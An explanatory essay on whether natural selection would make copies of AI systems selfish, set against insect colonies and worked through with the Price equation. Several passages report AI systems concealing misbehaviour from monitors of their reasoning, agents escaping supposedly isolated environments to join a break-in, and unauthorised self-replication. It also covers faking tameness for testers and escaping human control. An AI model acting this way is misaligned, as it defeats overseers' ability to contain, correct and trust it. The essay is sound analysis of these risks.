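# Would natural selection make copies of an AI system selfish? The argument weighed against insect colonies

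## What natural selection needs, and what it means to select a colony

Natural selection is change in a population caused by inherited differences that affect how many descendants its members leave. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the logic does not depend on living tissue. Some philosophers and AI researchers now apply it to AI systems, which people can copy far faster than any animal breeds. The worry is that selection will favour selfish systems. Ants and bees are an obvious possible counterexample, since an ant nest may hold thousands of workers that raise a queen's offspring and have none of their own.

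Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one AI model on a shared pool of computers, and one of them changes in a way that gets it copied more often. It might finish jobs slightly faster, for example, and the software that assigns machines might start more copies of whatever finishes fast. Its descendants may then crowd out the other copies, as cancerous cells crowd out healthy tissue, or all the copies may keep working together like ants in a nest. The answer depends on what natural selection needs to work, whether it acts on single copies or on the whole group, and what a copy can pass on.

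### Three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, now called Lewontin's conditions. He reworded them in 1985, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes that version in his chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. The conditions are variation (members of the population differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals) and differences in reproductive success (some variants leave more offspring than others).

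Godfrey-Smith also sets out about the simplest model that satisfies them. There are two types, A and B. Every individual copies itself exactly and then dies, and nobody joins or leaves. If A makes up a share $p$ of the population, and the two types leave on average $W_A$ and $W_B$ offspring, then A's share one generation later is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

Suppose A is the one copy in a thousand that differs from the rest, so that $p$ is 0.001, and its type leaves two successors per round while the ordinary type leaves one. A's type makes up just over half of the population after ten rounds and 99.9 percent after twenty.

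The takeover stops if any one condition is missing. Without variation, $p$ is 0 or 1 and stays there. Without a difference in success, $W_A$ equals $W_B$, so the two cancel and $p'$ equals $p$. Without heredity, A's greater success doesn't increase its share. For example, if one new copy in a thousand turns out to be an A whatever its parent was, then A's share in every later round is about one in a thousand, however many successors the previous As had.

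When all three conditions are met, change is likely but not guaranteed. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, which cancels their reproductive advantage and leaves the next generation with two of each again.

The $W$s in the formula are averages, so "fitter" means having more offspring on average. An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, however many it actually leaves. On this reading, fitness is the expected number of descendants that can themselves reproduce. For AI systems, it is the expected number of successors and copies that people or other systems will run. If a copy survives only because an engineer forgot to switch off its server, selection cannot act on that luck unless the copy's successors inherit it.

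Lewontin was explicit that the conditions require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes, and two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So the shared pool of computers in the opening case is not strictly necessary, because a variant that multiplied twice as fast would come to dominate even with machines to spare. When the pool is full, though, each extra copy of the variant displaces an ordinary one.

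Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used them to argue that competition will produce selfish AI systems. In the philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are minimal criteria, which a population can meet to very different degrees.

### How a colony can reproduce

If selection needs only variation, heredity and unequal success, it can act on things other than single organisms. Lewontin drew this conclusion and applied it to molecules, cells and whole populations. He wrote that a population survives if it has not died out, whatever its size, and reproduces by budding off new colonies that share its characteristics.

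Ants do this literally. According to *Pest categorisation of Solenopsis invicta*, a colony of the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* has one or more queens, who lay the eggs, and thousands of workers, sterile females who look after the queens and the brood. When the colony is six to eight months old, some pupae start to develop into winged males and females instead of workers. A mature colony may produce 4,000 to 6,000 of these a year. They leave the nest in swarms and mate. The males die soon afterwards, and each mated female looks for a place to start her own nest, typically a few hundred metres away.

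Harvester ant colonies take longer to reproduce. According to *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, a new queen sheds her wings, digs into the soil and raises a small first batch of workers, sometimes using only her body fat. The colony then needs a few years before it sends out winged ants. Queens of two harvester species hold the longevity records among ants, at 42 and 37 years, so one generation of colonies can outlast many generations of workers. A colony grows by adding workers, but it reproduces only when a daughter founds another colony.

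The biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, checks the honeybee hive against Lewontin's list. Hives differ from one another and leave daughter hives, which resemble the parent because they descend from the eggs of a single queen. Differences between colonies can also affect how many daughters they leave. *The sociometry and sociogenesis of reproduction in the Florida harvester ant* reports that 17 of 19 excavated nests were reproducing, and that all 17 had more than 700 workers. A colony that is slow to add workers may well breed late. Colonies also compete directly, for instance over foraging ground.

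A sterile worker has no offspring, but her colony can pass on her diligence through her relatives. She got her genes from the queen and the queen's mate, as did her winged sisters, the young queens. A gene that makes workers forage better leaves no descendants through the foragers, but some of the young queens that the extra food helps to raise carry it unexpressed, and it turns up again in their workers.

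Selection can therefore act on ants at two levels. In many species a worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If she does this while her sisters forage, more of the colony's males are her sons, so within-colony selection (selection among the members of one colony) favours her. But if nests full of such workers send out fewer new queens, colony-level selection (selection among whole colonies that differ in how many new colonies they start) acts against her. Biologists have a formula for adding up the two effects.

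### Superorganisms, relatedness and clones

A superorganism is a colony so integrated that selection acts almost entirely on the colony, and its workers serve its reproduction much as the cells of a body serve the animal's. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler introduced the idea about a century ago. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* reprints a passage in which he says he can find no purpose in an ant colony beyond surviving until it can produce other colonies of the same sort.

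Many biologists prefer to define a superorganism by anatomy, which they can check directly. *Superorganismal anisogamy* defines it as a colony whose castes differ irreversibly in anatomy and cannot do without each other, with queens and males as the reproductive tissue and workers as the rest of the body. A stricter version adds that workers never mate, but some bumble bee workers can. Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism*, kept 90 young workers of one species alone for a week, and 31 of them then mated, while none of the 90 that had stayed in their nests did. Artificially inseminated workers could also found colonies, though these averaged about 14 workers, compared with 137 in colonies founded by queens. It seems safest to treat "superorganism" as the far end of a scale.

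Lewontin had a different reservation about calling a colony one big individual. The workers are not genetically identical to the queen. Some ant colonies have more than one queen, and a honeybee queen mates with several males, so that many of her daughters are only half-sisters.

Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two random members of the population. Between siblings in a family founded by one mother and one father, it averages 0.5. In a clonal group, which descends from a single ancestor by copying without sex, it is 1 or very close to 1. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains how this difference affects conflict within the group. Every member of a clone is equally related to every possible offspring of the group, so a cell that gives up dividing to help its sister cells loses nothing genetically.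 In a family, a worker may be more closely related to her own sons than to her mother's, which creates a potential conflict over whose sons are raised.

But a clone keeps its relatedness of 1 only until one of its members mutates. Although an animal's body grows from one fertilised egg, it can still get cancer. Lewontin counted tumours as natural selection among cells, in which some cells lose the control that normally stops them dividing, compete with their neighbours and crowd them out.

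### What an AI copy is

At first sight, copies of an AI model look like perfect clones. A developer copies a file of weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. A copy is a running AI system with the same weights as another.

Copies of an AI system are harder to count than ants. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model itself (its architecture and weights) from a physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model) and a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). Hardware is a poor guide to the number of copies, because one processor can handle many conversations in parallel, and a single conversation may run in New York for one turn and in Texas for the next. For selection, the virtual instance is usually the sensible unit, because it is what somebody starts, keeps going or ends.

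Each copy works from its own context, meaning its instructions, documents and earlier exchanges. It may also have memory in the form of searchable notes, which several copies may share. Developers generally don't change the weights while a model is in use, so two copies normally differ only in context and memory.

Whether such a difference can spread depends on what is copied next. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy can include the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Suppose the odd copy among the thousand has discovered a trick while working. If only the weights are copied, its successors start without the trick, and Lewontin's second condition fails for that trait. If the conversation is copied too, or the odd copy leaves a note that later copies read, the trait can be passed on. The odd copy is then a variant, an AI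 system that differs from its relatives in something it can pass on, even though its weights match theirs exactly.

Variants can also differ in their weights. Developers often train a finished model further for a particular job, which is known as fine-tuning and changes the weights slightly. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes between sharing an original large training run and sharing every weight, two standards that people tend to confuse. Two systems are copies only if they share every weight.

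*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. Developers copy, modify or deploy these models, use them to train successors, or drop them. A successor, such as the next release, may inherit a model's weights or only its architecture, dataset or training recipe. On this account, adjusting weights within one training run corresponds to an organism growing up, and selection occurs only when some finished models leave more descendants than others.

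The population may be a thousand running copies, a family of fine-tuned variants or a developer's successive releases, and Lewontin's conditions could hold for one of these and fail for another. The conditions also apply to groups, so a thousand copies working on one project are like an ant colony, as far as selection is concerned, only if such groups differ, produce new groups like themselves, and do so at different rates.

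### Selfish toward whom

In the biological sense, a selfish act improves the actor's own survival or reproduction and harms others. For AI copies, it matters a great deal whether those others are fellow copies or outsiders. A copy that takes computing time from the copies beside it, or overwrites their notes so that later copies read its own, is selfish toward fellow copies. But a thousand copies that never interfere with each other could cooperate to occupy machines that their owners wanted for something else. They would be selfish toward outsiders, including humans.

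Among insects, too, peace within a colony is no evidence of peace with outsiders. A harvester ant colony gets better with age at holding its foraging ground against neighbouring colonies, and it needs cooperative workers to do so. Similarly, showing that AI copies would not turn on one another would not show how they would treat people.

Neither kind of selfishness has to involve a selfish motive. Bourke defines altruism by its effect on reproduction. An altruist has fewer offspring over its lifetime, and another individual benefits reproductively. A skin cell is an altruist by that definition. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about selfishness. A gene for docility in dogs is a "selfish replicator" because it spreads whenever breeders favour docile dogs, but carrying it doesn't make the dogs more selfish.

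Motives are easier to confuse with effects when a system can talk about itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) observes that a language model might identify with its weights or its goal, which can exist in many places at once, instead of with one running instance. Such a model might accept a fellow copy as its replacement because it would think nobody had been lost. That preference would not settle which variant ends up with more copies. A variant that multiplies because it costs little to run, and takes the places of others in a full pool, is selfish toward its fellow copies in the biologist's sense even if it has no wishes.

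## The argument that selection favours selfish AI systems, and the reply from domestication

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave the best-known argument that selection will make AI systems selfish. It has four premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on AI systems.
2. Competition between companies and between armies leaves people little real choice about which systems spread.
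3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature will not lead AI systems to spare humans.

If all four hold, the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, and people may lose control of them.

In support of the first premise, Hendrycks notes that buyers want AI systems for different jobs, so the systems will vary. Developers reuse weights, architectures and training data, so new systems will resemble old ones. Some will also spread faster than others, whether because they are useful, because they only appear useful, or because they are so much a part of a company's daily work that nobody wants to switch them off.

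Hendrycks illustrates how competition limits choice by imagining companies that give their AI systems different rules. A careful company tells its system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, so it does better on average, and other companies must copy it or lose business. Competition also reduces supervision, because a company whose system has run its advertising for a year without needing correction can save money by no longer checking it. People still make these decisions, but he thinks competition largely determines them, so he does not separate artificial selection, or breeding, from natural selection. In his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

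His historical evidence is weaker. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep learning later displaced such programs because it performed better, although even developers cannot fully explain what deep learning systems do. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that selfish systems beat unselfish ones.

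Hendrycks uses animals to argue that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would soon disappear. Altruism does evolve, as in ants, but he thinks none of the ways it evolves would protect people. Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer, and humans may have little to offer systems far more capable than they are. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they share one's genes, would make AI systems favour other AI systems. Selection between groups wouldn't help either, because a group of AI systems that included humans would lose to a group without them unless the humans were useful. He doesn't count on intelligence to bring good morals, since AI systems might discover moral truths that are bad for humans, or discover good ones and ignore them.

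### What Hendrycks counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour tends to propagate its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information that she shares with her sisters and the queen. By the same reasoning, he often calls AI systems selfish when they help one another but not humans.

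His main conclusion is therefore about outsiders. It is compatible with perfect peace among copies, and he even predicts something like it in his remarks on kin selection, so cooperation inside an ant nest doesn't contradict this part of his case. He also warns of perpetual conflict among AI systems, but he expects the rivals to be systems with dissimilar information, and copies with the same weights would be the closest kin possible. But he doubts that a well-adapted system would make only exact copies of itself, because a competitor that found one weakness could then defeat them all.

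His list of selfish behaviours is broad. It includes pretending to be well-behaved until it is safe to stop, being charming enough that people object to a shutdown, and automating a task so that workers lose their jobs. The last criterion would make the power loom selfish too. This breadth makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the result less alarming, because evidence that the market rewards labour-saving machines does not show that it rewards machines that seize power.

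### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned relying so heavily on a series of verbal arguments. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked for a formal model like those in economics and evolutionary biology journals. He wanted the model to include two simple ideas. The first is that humans copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't seek out ruthless assistants. The second is that humans can set terms for AI systems, as employers do for staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

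In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which human approval affects which AI systems reproduce. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to replicate. General prosperity doesn't make up for the aligned copy's lost replication, because if the people it helps then run more AI systems of every kind, self-directed lineages share the benefit without having helped.

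Helping people can protect a lineage of copies against shared failures. Copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault may stop many of them at once. If people then restart only the copies that served them, a lineage with some aligned copies can recover from a failure that would wipe out a wholly self-directed one.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a simple version of the arithmetic. Every copy in a lineage faces the same choice between pressing on with a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards obedience. Copies that made the rewarded choice each leave $m$ successors, and the others leave none. If a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate, in logarithms, is

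$$\log m + 0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.8. If $m$ is 2, a lineage that splits 80 to 20 grows by about 21 percent per generation in the long run, and one that splits evenly stays the same size. A lineage whose copies all choose the task doubles every generation until the environment first rewards obedience, and then it dies out. Yet always choosing the task gives a single copy its best chance of success, 80 percent against 68 percent for following the mixture.

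In Lo and Zhao's model, the insurance benefits a lineage only if people restart the right copies and the lineage needs them to. If people offer only restarts, selection favours no alignment when their accuracy is below a minimum, even in lineages that can't restart themselves. It also favours none when a lineage's self-reliance is above a certain level, however accurate people are. Telling good systems from bad takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still get much of the benefit, so selection among people can make the habit less common. Even where some alignment survives, it may be too little for humans to survive. Cowen's point that people choose what pleases them is therefore strong while people control the restarts and judge well, but much weaker once AI systems can manage without them. The model does not show how close real systems are to either limit.

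### Tierra

Parasites have already evolved among self-copying programs. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs competed for computing time and memory.

Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long. It measured itself once and then looped endlessly, reserving memory for a daughter, copying itself there and splitting the daughter off. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the 80 instructions did nothing when executed. In groups of four, they served as labels that the program used to find its beginning, end and copying routine. Random changes to the instructions supplied variation. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, a "time slicer" shared out computing time evenly, and a "reaper" made room by removing the programs that were oldest or had made the most errors. Ray set no goal for the programs beyond surviving under these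 rules.

Parasites soon appeared, shorter programs that had lost the copying routine. When a parasite searched for the routine's label, it found the label in a neighbour's memory and ran the neighbour's routine. Parasites had less to copy, so they could multiply faster as long as there were hosts nearby. Other programs then evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray reports that genetically uniform communities followed, whose members could reproduce only in cooperative groups. He reports that cheating programs, which he called hyper-hyper-parasites, then invaded these groups.

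Tierra's programs had no intelligence and no goals, so selfishness among copies evidently needs neither. In the uniform communities, near-identical programs did come to cooperate, as members of a clone might, but cheats still got in. But Tierra's programs started their own copies, mutated constantly and could run code in each other's memory. AI copies that people start from a fixed file of weights differ in at least the first two respects. Tierra also had no outsiders to exploit, so it is evidence only about whether copies turn on one another.

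### Dogs, cats and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that anyone can predict selfishness from that. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations along several scales, including how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. Wild populations that score well on all the scales are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases, because they spread at different rates but have no source of mutations.

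AI development also looks marginal on some of these scales. Companies copy ideas from their rivals, so many traits pass between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring, which is called horizontal transmission. This tangles lines of descent and weakens selection on any one of them. Engineers also replace whole designs at once, whereas evolution in the wild mostly works through small changes. The difference Boudry and Friederich emphasise most is that intelligent agents choose among AI systems with some idea of what they want.

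They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that natural selection acts on AI, but when he infers that it will produce selfishness, his examples come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Dogs also meet the minimal definition. They differ in temperament, they inherit it, and people have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This has made many breeds docile.

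By the usual biological criterion, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are fully domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

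Hendrycks partly anticipated this reply, since he thinks competition leaves the breeder little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that grew safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline can go bankrupt after a security failure, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. AI companies may also lack an incentive that airlines had, since the people most at risk in a crash were the airlines' own customers. When a product harms people who never bought it, customers have less reason to stop buying it, so nearly all the pressure for safety must come from regulation and the courts.

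Deliberate selection can also go wrong without competition, because foresight protects people only to the extent that the breeders measure what they care about. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that produce variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning works well, this is faster than natural selection. But if the evaluation measures the wrong thing, testing more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving.

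### Could an AI system fake tameness?

A clever enough animal could fool a breeder by acting tame whenever the breeder was looking. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection themselves. An AI system with situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how people train and select it, might work out which traits would get it discarded and hide them.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that deceives its designers must already be selfish, or it would have no reason to hide anything. Using deception to explain how selfishness evolves therefore risks being circular. For the explanation to be properly Darwinian, deception would have to last through many generations, each a little more selfish than the one before, without the designers selecting effectively against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

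This is a fair answer about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't cover every way deception could matter. Selfishness might first appear by accident in training, and selection might then preserve it because testers failed to notice it. Deception in the biologist's sense doesn't require a motive. If some variants happen to behave better in tests than in use, and people choose between variants by their test results, those variants will multiply.

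*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* presents a model in which, when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour lineages that appear aligned, or that evade control, over lineages that are aligned. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened during training, not through selection across generations, but it shows that pressure on visible conduct can produce concealment, with no need to assume that the model was selfish beforehand.

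### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich offer only conditional reassurance. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape human control and breed on their own. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and had some source of variation, blind selection could take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners use it to build their offspring.

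They make one exception, for AI systems intelligent enough to understand their own reproduction. Such systems might plan their successors deliberately, so escaping human control would not automatically mean blind evolution. This may be right, but it is not much comfort to humans, because a population that directs its own evolution has no obvious reason to select for docility towards people, the trait that made the dogs reassuring.

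### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

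This is almost the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral, but the three think the comparison with farm animals gives false comfort. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them one by one. The title refers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two and ends up with two enchanted brooms. Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS published a condensed version as a comment in July, together with a reply.

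According to the April paper, farmers select for superficial traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. AI developers, on this account, select for cognitive capacity, and humans can control other species largely because they have more of it. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for capacity for decades, and that these computers now easily beat grandmasters but are no harder to control.

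The chess example shows that ability can grow without any urge to dominate, but a chess program can only choose moves. Many current AI systems write and run code, and the skills that complete a task can also get round a restriction. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan and colleagues caution that this does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The incident still shows that capable systems can be hard to contain, whether or not selection played a part.

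The next objection is that an AI system can have many breeders. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it, and in the April paper the authors compare the result to ecology more than to husbandry. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals for whatever gets past filters. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders. Breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. Harm would still follow if some breeders wanted harmful things, but he would blame those people rather than blind evolution.

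Boudry seems right that many breeders do not amount to blind selection, but this is less reassuring than he suggests. One badly bred lineage that spreads well could be enough to create the danger, even if other AI systems did not become selfish towards humans, and blaming its human breeders would not make it easier to stop.

The two sides also disagree about how close present methods come to an ecosystem. The April paper's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of AI coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents the system picks. That makes the system a breeder scenario by the April paper's definition.

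According to the April paper, AI systems already deceive people and retain hidden triggers after ordinary safety procedures. Boudry thinks language models mostly continue whatever story people place them in, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes like a rogue AI. He adds that companies retrain models that misbehave, which puts deceptive ones at a disadvantage.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. That leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin. On this version of the argument, deception is a possible cause of selection instead of its product, so the charge of circularity no longer applies. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit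 prompting, or exploited weaknesses in the host computer to copy themselves without authorisation. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it misleads someone. A moth with false markings on its wings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes spread if the markings fool birds, whereas the model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is plausible for an ordinary conversation, but less so for a test that decides whether a developer releases a model, because a variant that passes by misleading the testers does leave more copies.

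### The comparison with antibiotics

The April paper warns that if people try to eradicate feral AI, any containment that is less than fully effective will select for systems that can get round it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, and also thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them.

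He expects an arms race but no catastrophe. Malware writers and defenders have fought for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He admits that humans wiped out many large animals, but those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for people.

The record of defence against malware is weaker evidence than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because the viruses lack a source of mutations, so decades of successful defence have mostly been against programs that changed only when a person rewrote them. Domesticated systems will help defend against feral ones only if they are about as capable and stay on the human side.

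### Facts and precaution

The disagreements so far are about facts, and experiments or events could settle them. They include whether capable systems are harder to control, how many breeders select for harmful traits, whether deception helps a system spread, and how an arms race would go. The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime, and more data about AI would not settle that by itself.

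Boudry mostly agrees with Müller and colleagues on the facts about testing, but they disagree about how much a rare failure would matter. Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will observe behaviour without understanding what produces it, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. A breeder who misjudges a dog can put it down after it bites someone, but that kind of remedy would come too late if an AI system's first failure were irreversible.

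Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of human society, they think regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for avoidable deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched Golden Rice could have prevented. He allows that a special rule for irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to predict what AI systems will want.

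In the April paper, Müller and colleagues also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases emerge before the pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, or that regulation could have closed them.

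Their recommendations are fairly similar. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control of AI reproduction, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, though he does not accept the precautionary principle as a blanket argument for regulation.

A ban of either kind needs a test for when an AI system has become able to evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, proposes checking for five properties. Assessors would ask whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether anything alters them along the way, whether any pressures favour some variants over others, and whether the system has access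 to outside resources such as cloud computers. Under the proposal, developers of high-impact systems would have to keep records of descent, as dog breeders do, and no system could deploy itself without supervision or acquire cloud computing on its own.

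## How selection within groups and between groups adds up

When a worker ant lays her own eggs, selection within her colony and selection between colonies work against each other, and the same could happen in groups of AI copies. In 1972 the geneticist George Price published an equation that expresses both effects in the same units, so anyone who can measure them can tell which is larger.

### The two-level Price equation

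Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines of algebra. Take a population divided into groups. Group $g$ contains a share $q_g$ of all the members, who have an average fitness $w_g$ and an average value $z_g$ of some trait. After one generation, list every descendant under its parent's group, even if it has since moved. Group $g$ then accounts for a share $q'_g = q_g w_g/\bar w$ of the population, where $\bar w$ is the mean fitness of everyone. If $z'_g$ is the average trait among the group's descendants, the population's average changes by

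$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_g q'_g z'_g - \sum_g q_g z_g = \sum_g (q'_g - q_g)\,z_g + \sum_g q'_g\,(z'_g - z_g)$$

The first sum on the right covers changes in each group's share of the population, and the second covers changes in each group's average.

Multiplying both sides by $\bar w$ and replacing $q'_g$ with $q_g w_g/\bar w$ turns the first sum into the covariance of group fitness and group trait. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so this one is positive if the groups with more of the trait are fitter. The second sum becomes the average of $w_g \Delta z_g$ over the groups.

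The same reasoning works inside each group, with the members in place of the groups. There, $w_g \Delta z_g$ equals the covariance of the members' fitness with their trait, plus a remainder for offspring that differ from their parents. Putting this back into the equation for the whole population gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}_g(w_g, z_g) + \mathrm{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Cov}_i(w_{gi}, z_{gi})\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[w_{gi}\,\Delta z_{gi}\big]$$

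where $i$ labels the members of a group and E means an average. So mean fitness times the change in the trait equals the covariance of group fitness with group trait (selection between groups), plus the average covariance within groups (selection within groups), plus a term for imperfect inheritance.

The inheritance term is zero if offspring match their parents. Frank points out that it covers every cause of change other than selection, even lightning strikes. It could be large for AI systems that design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent, as Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Many applications leave the term out. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), for example, uses only the other two terms to describe competition among departments, teams and firms.

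### Two groups of a hundred

Suppose there are two groups of 100 AI copies, and some of the copies, called cooperators, spend time correcting notes that their whole group reads. A copy's fitness is 1 plus the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it is a cooperator itself. Successors inherit their parent's type exactly, so the inheritance term is zero.

In the first group, 80 of the 100 copies cooperate. These cooperators have a fitness of 1.6 and leave 128 successors, while the other 20 copies have a fitness of 1.8 and leave 36, so the cooperators' share falls to 78 percent. In the second group, only 20 of the 100 copies cooperate. They leave 20 successors and the other 80 copies leave 96, so the cooperators' share falls to 17 percent. But across both groups, the next generation has 148 cooperators out of 280, and their share rises from 50 percent to 52.9 percent because the more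 cooperative group grew more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Price equation separates the two effects. Average fitness is 1.64 in the first group and 1.16 in the second, each 0.24 from the overall mean of 1.4. The groups' shares of cooperators are each 0.3 from their mean, in the same direction as fitness, so the between-group term is 0.24 × 0.3, or 0.072. Within each group the covariance is −0.032, because cooperating lowers a member's fitness by 0.2 and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The sum is 0.040, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives a rise of 2.9 percentage points in the overall share of cooperators.

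The same 100 cooperators do better or worse depending on how they are divided between the two groups. In every row of this table, mean fitness is 1.4 and half of all copies cooperate at the start.

| Cooperators in the two groups | Between-group term | Within-group term | Overall share one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.072 | −0.032 | 52.9% |
| 100% and 0% | 0.200 | 0 | 64.3% |
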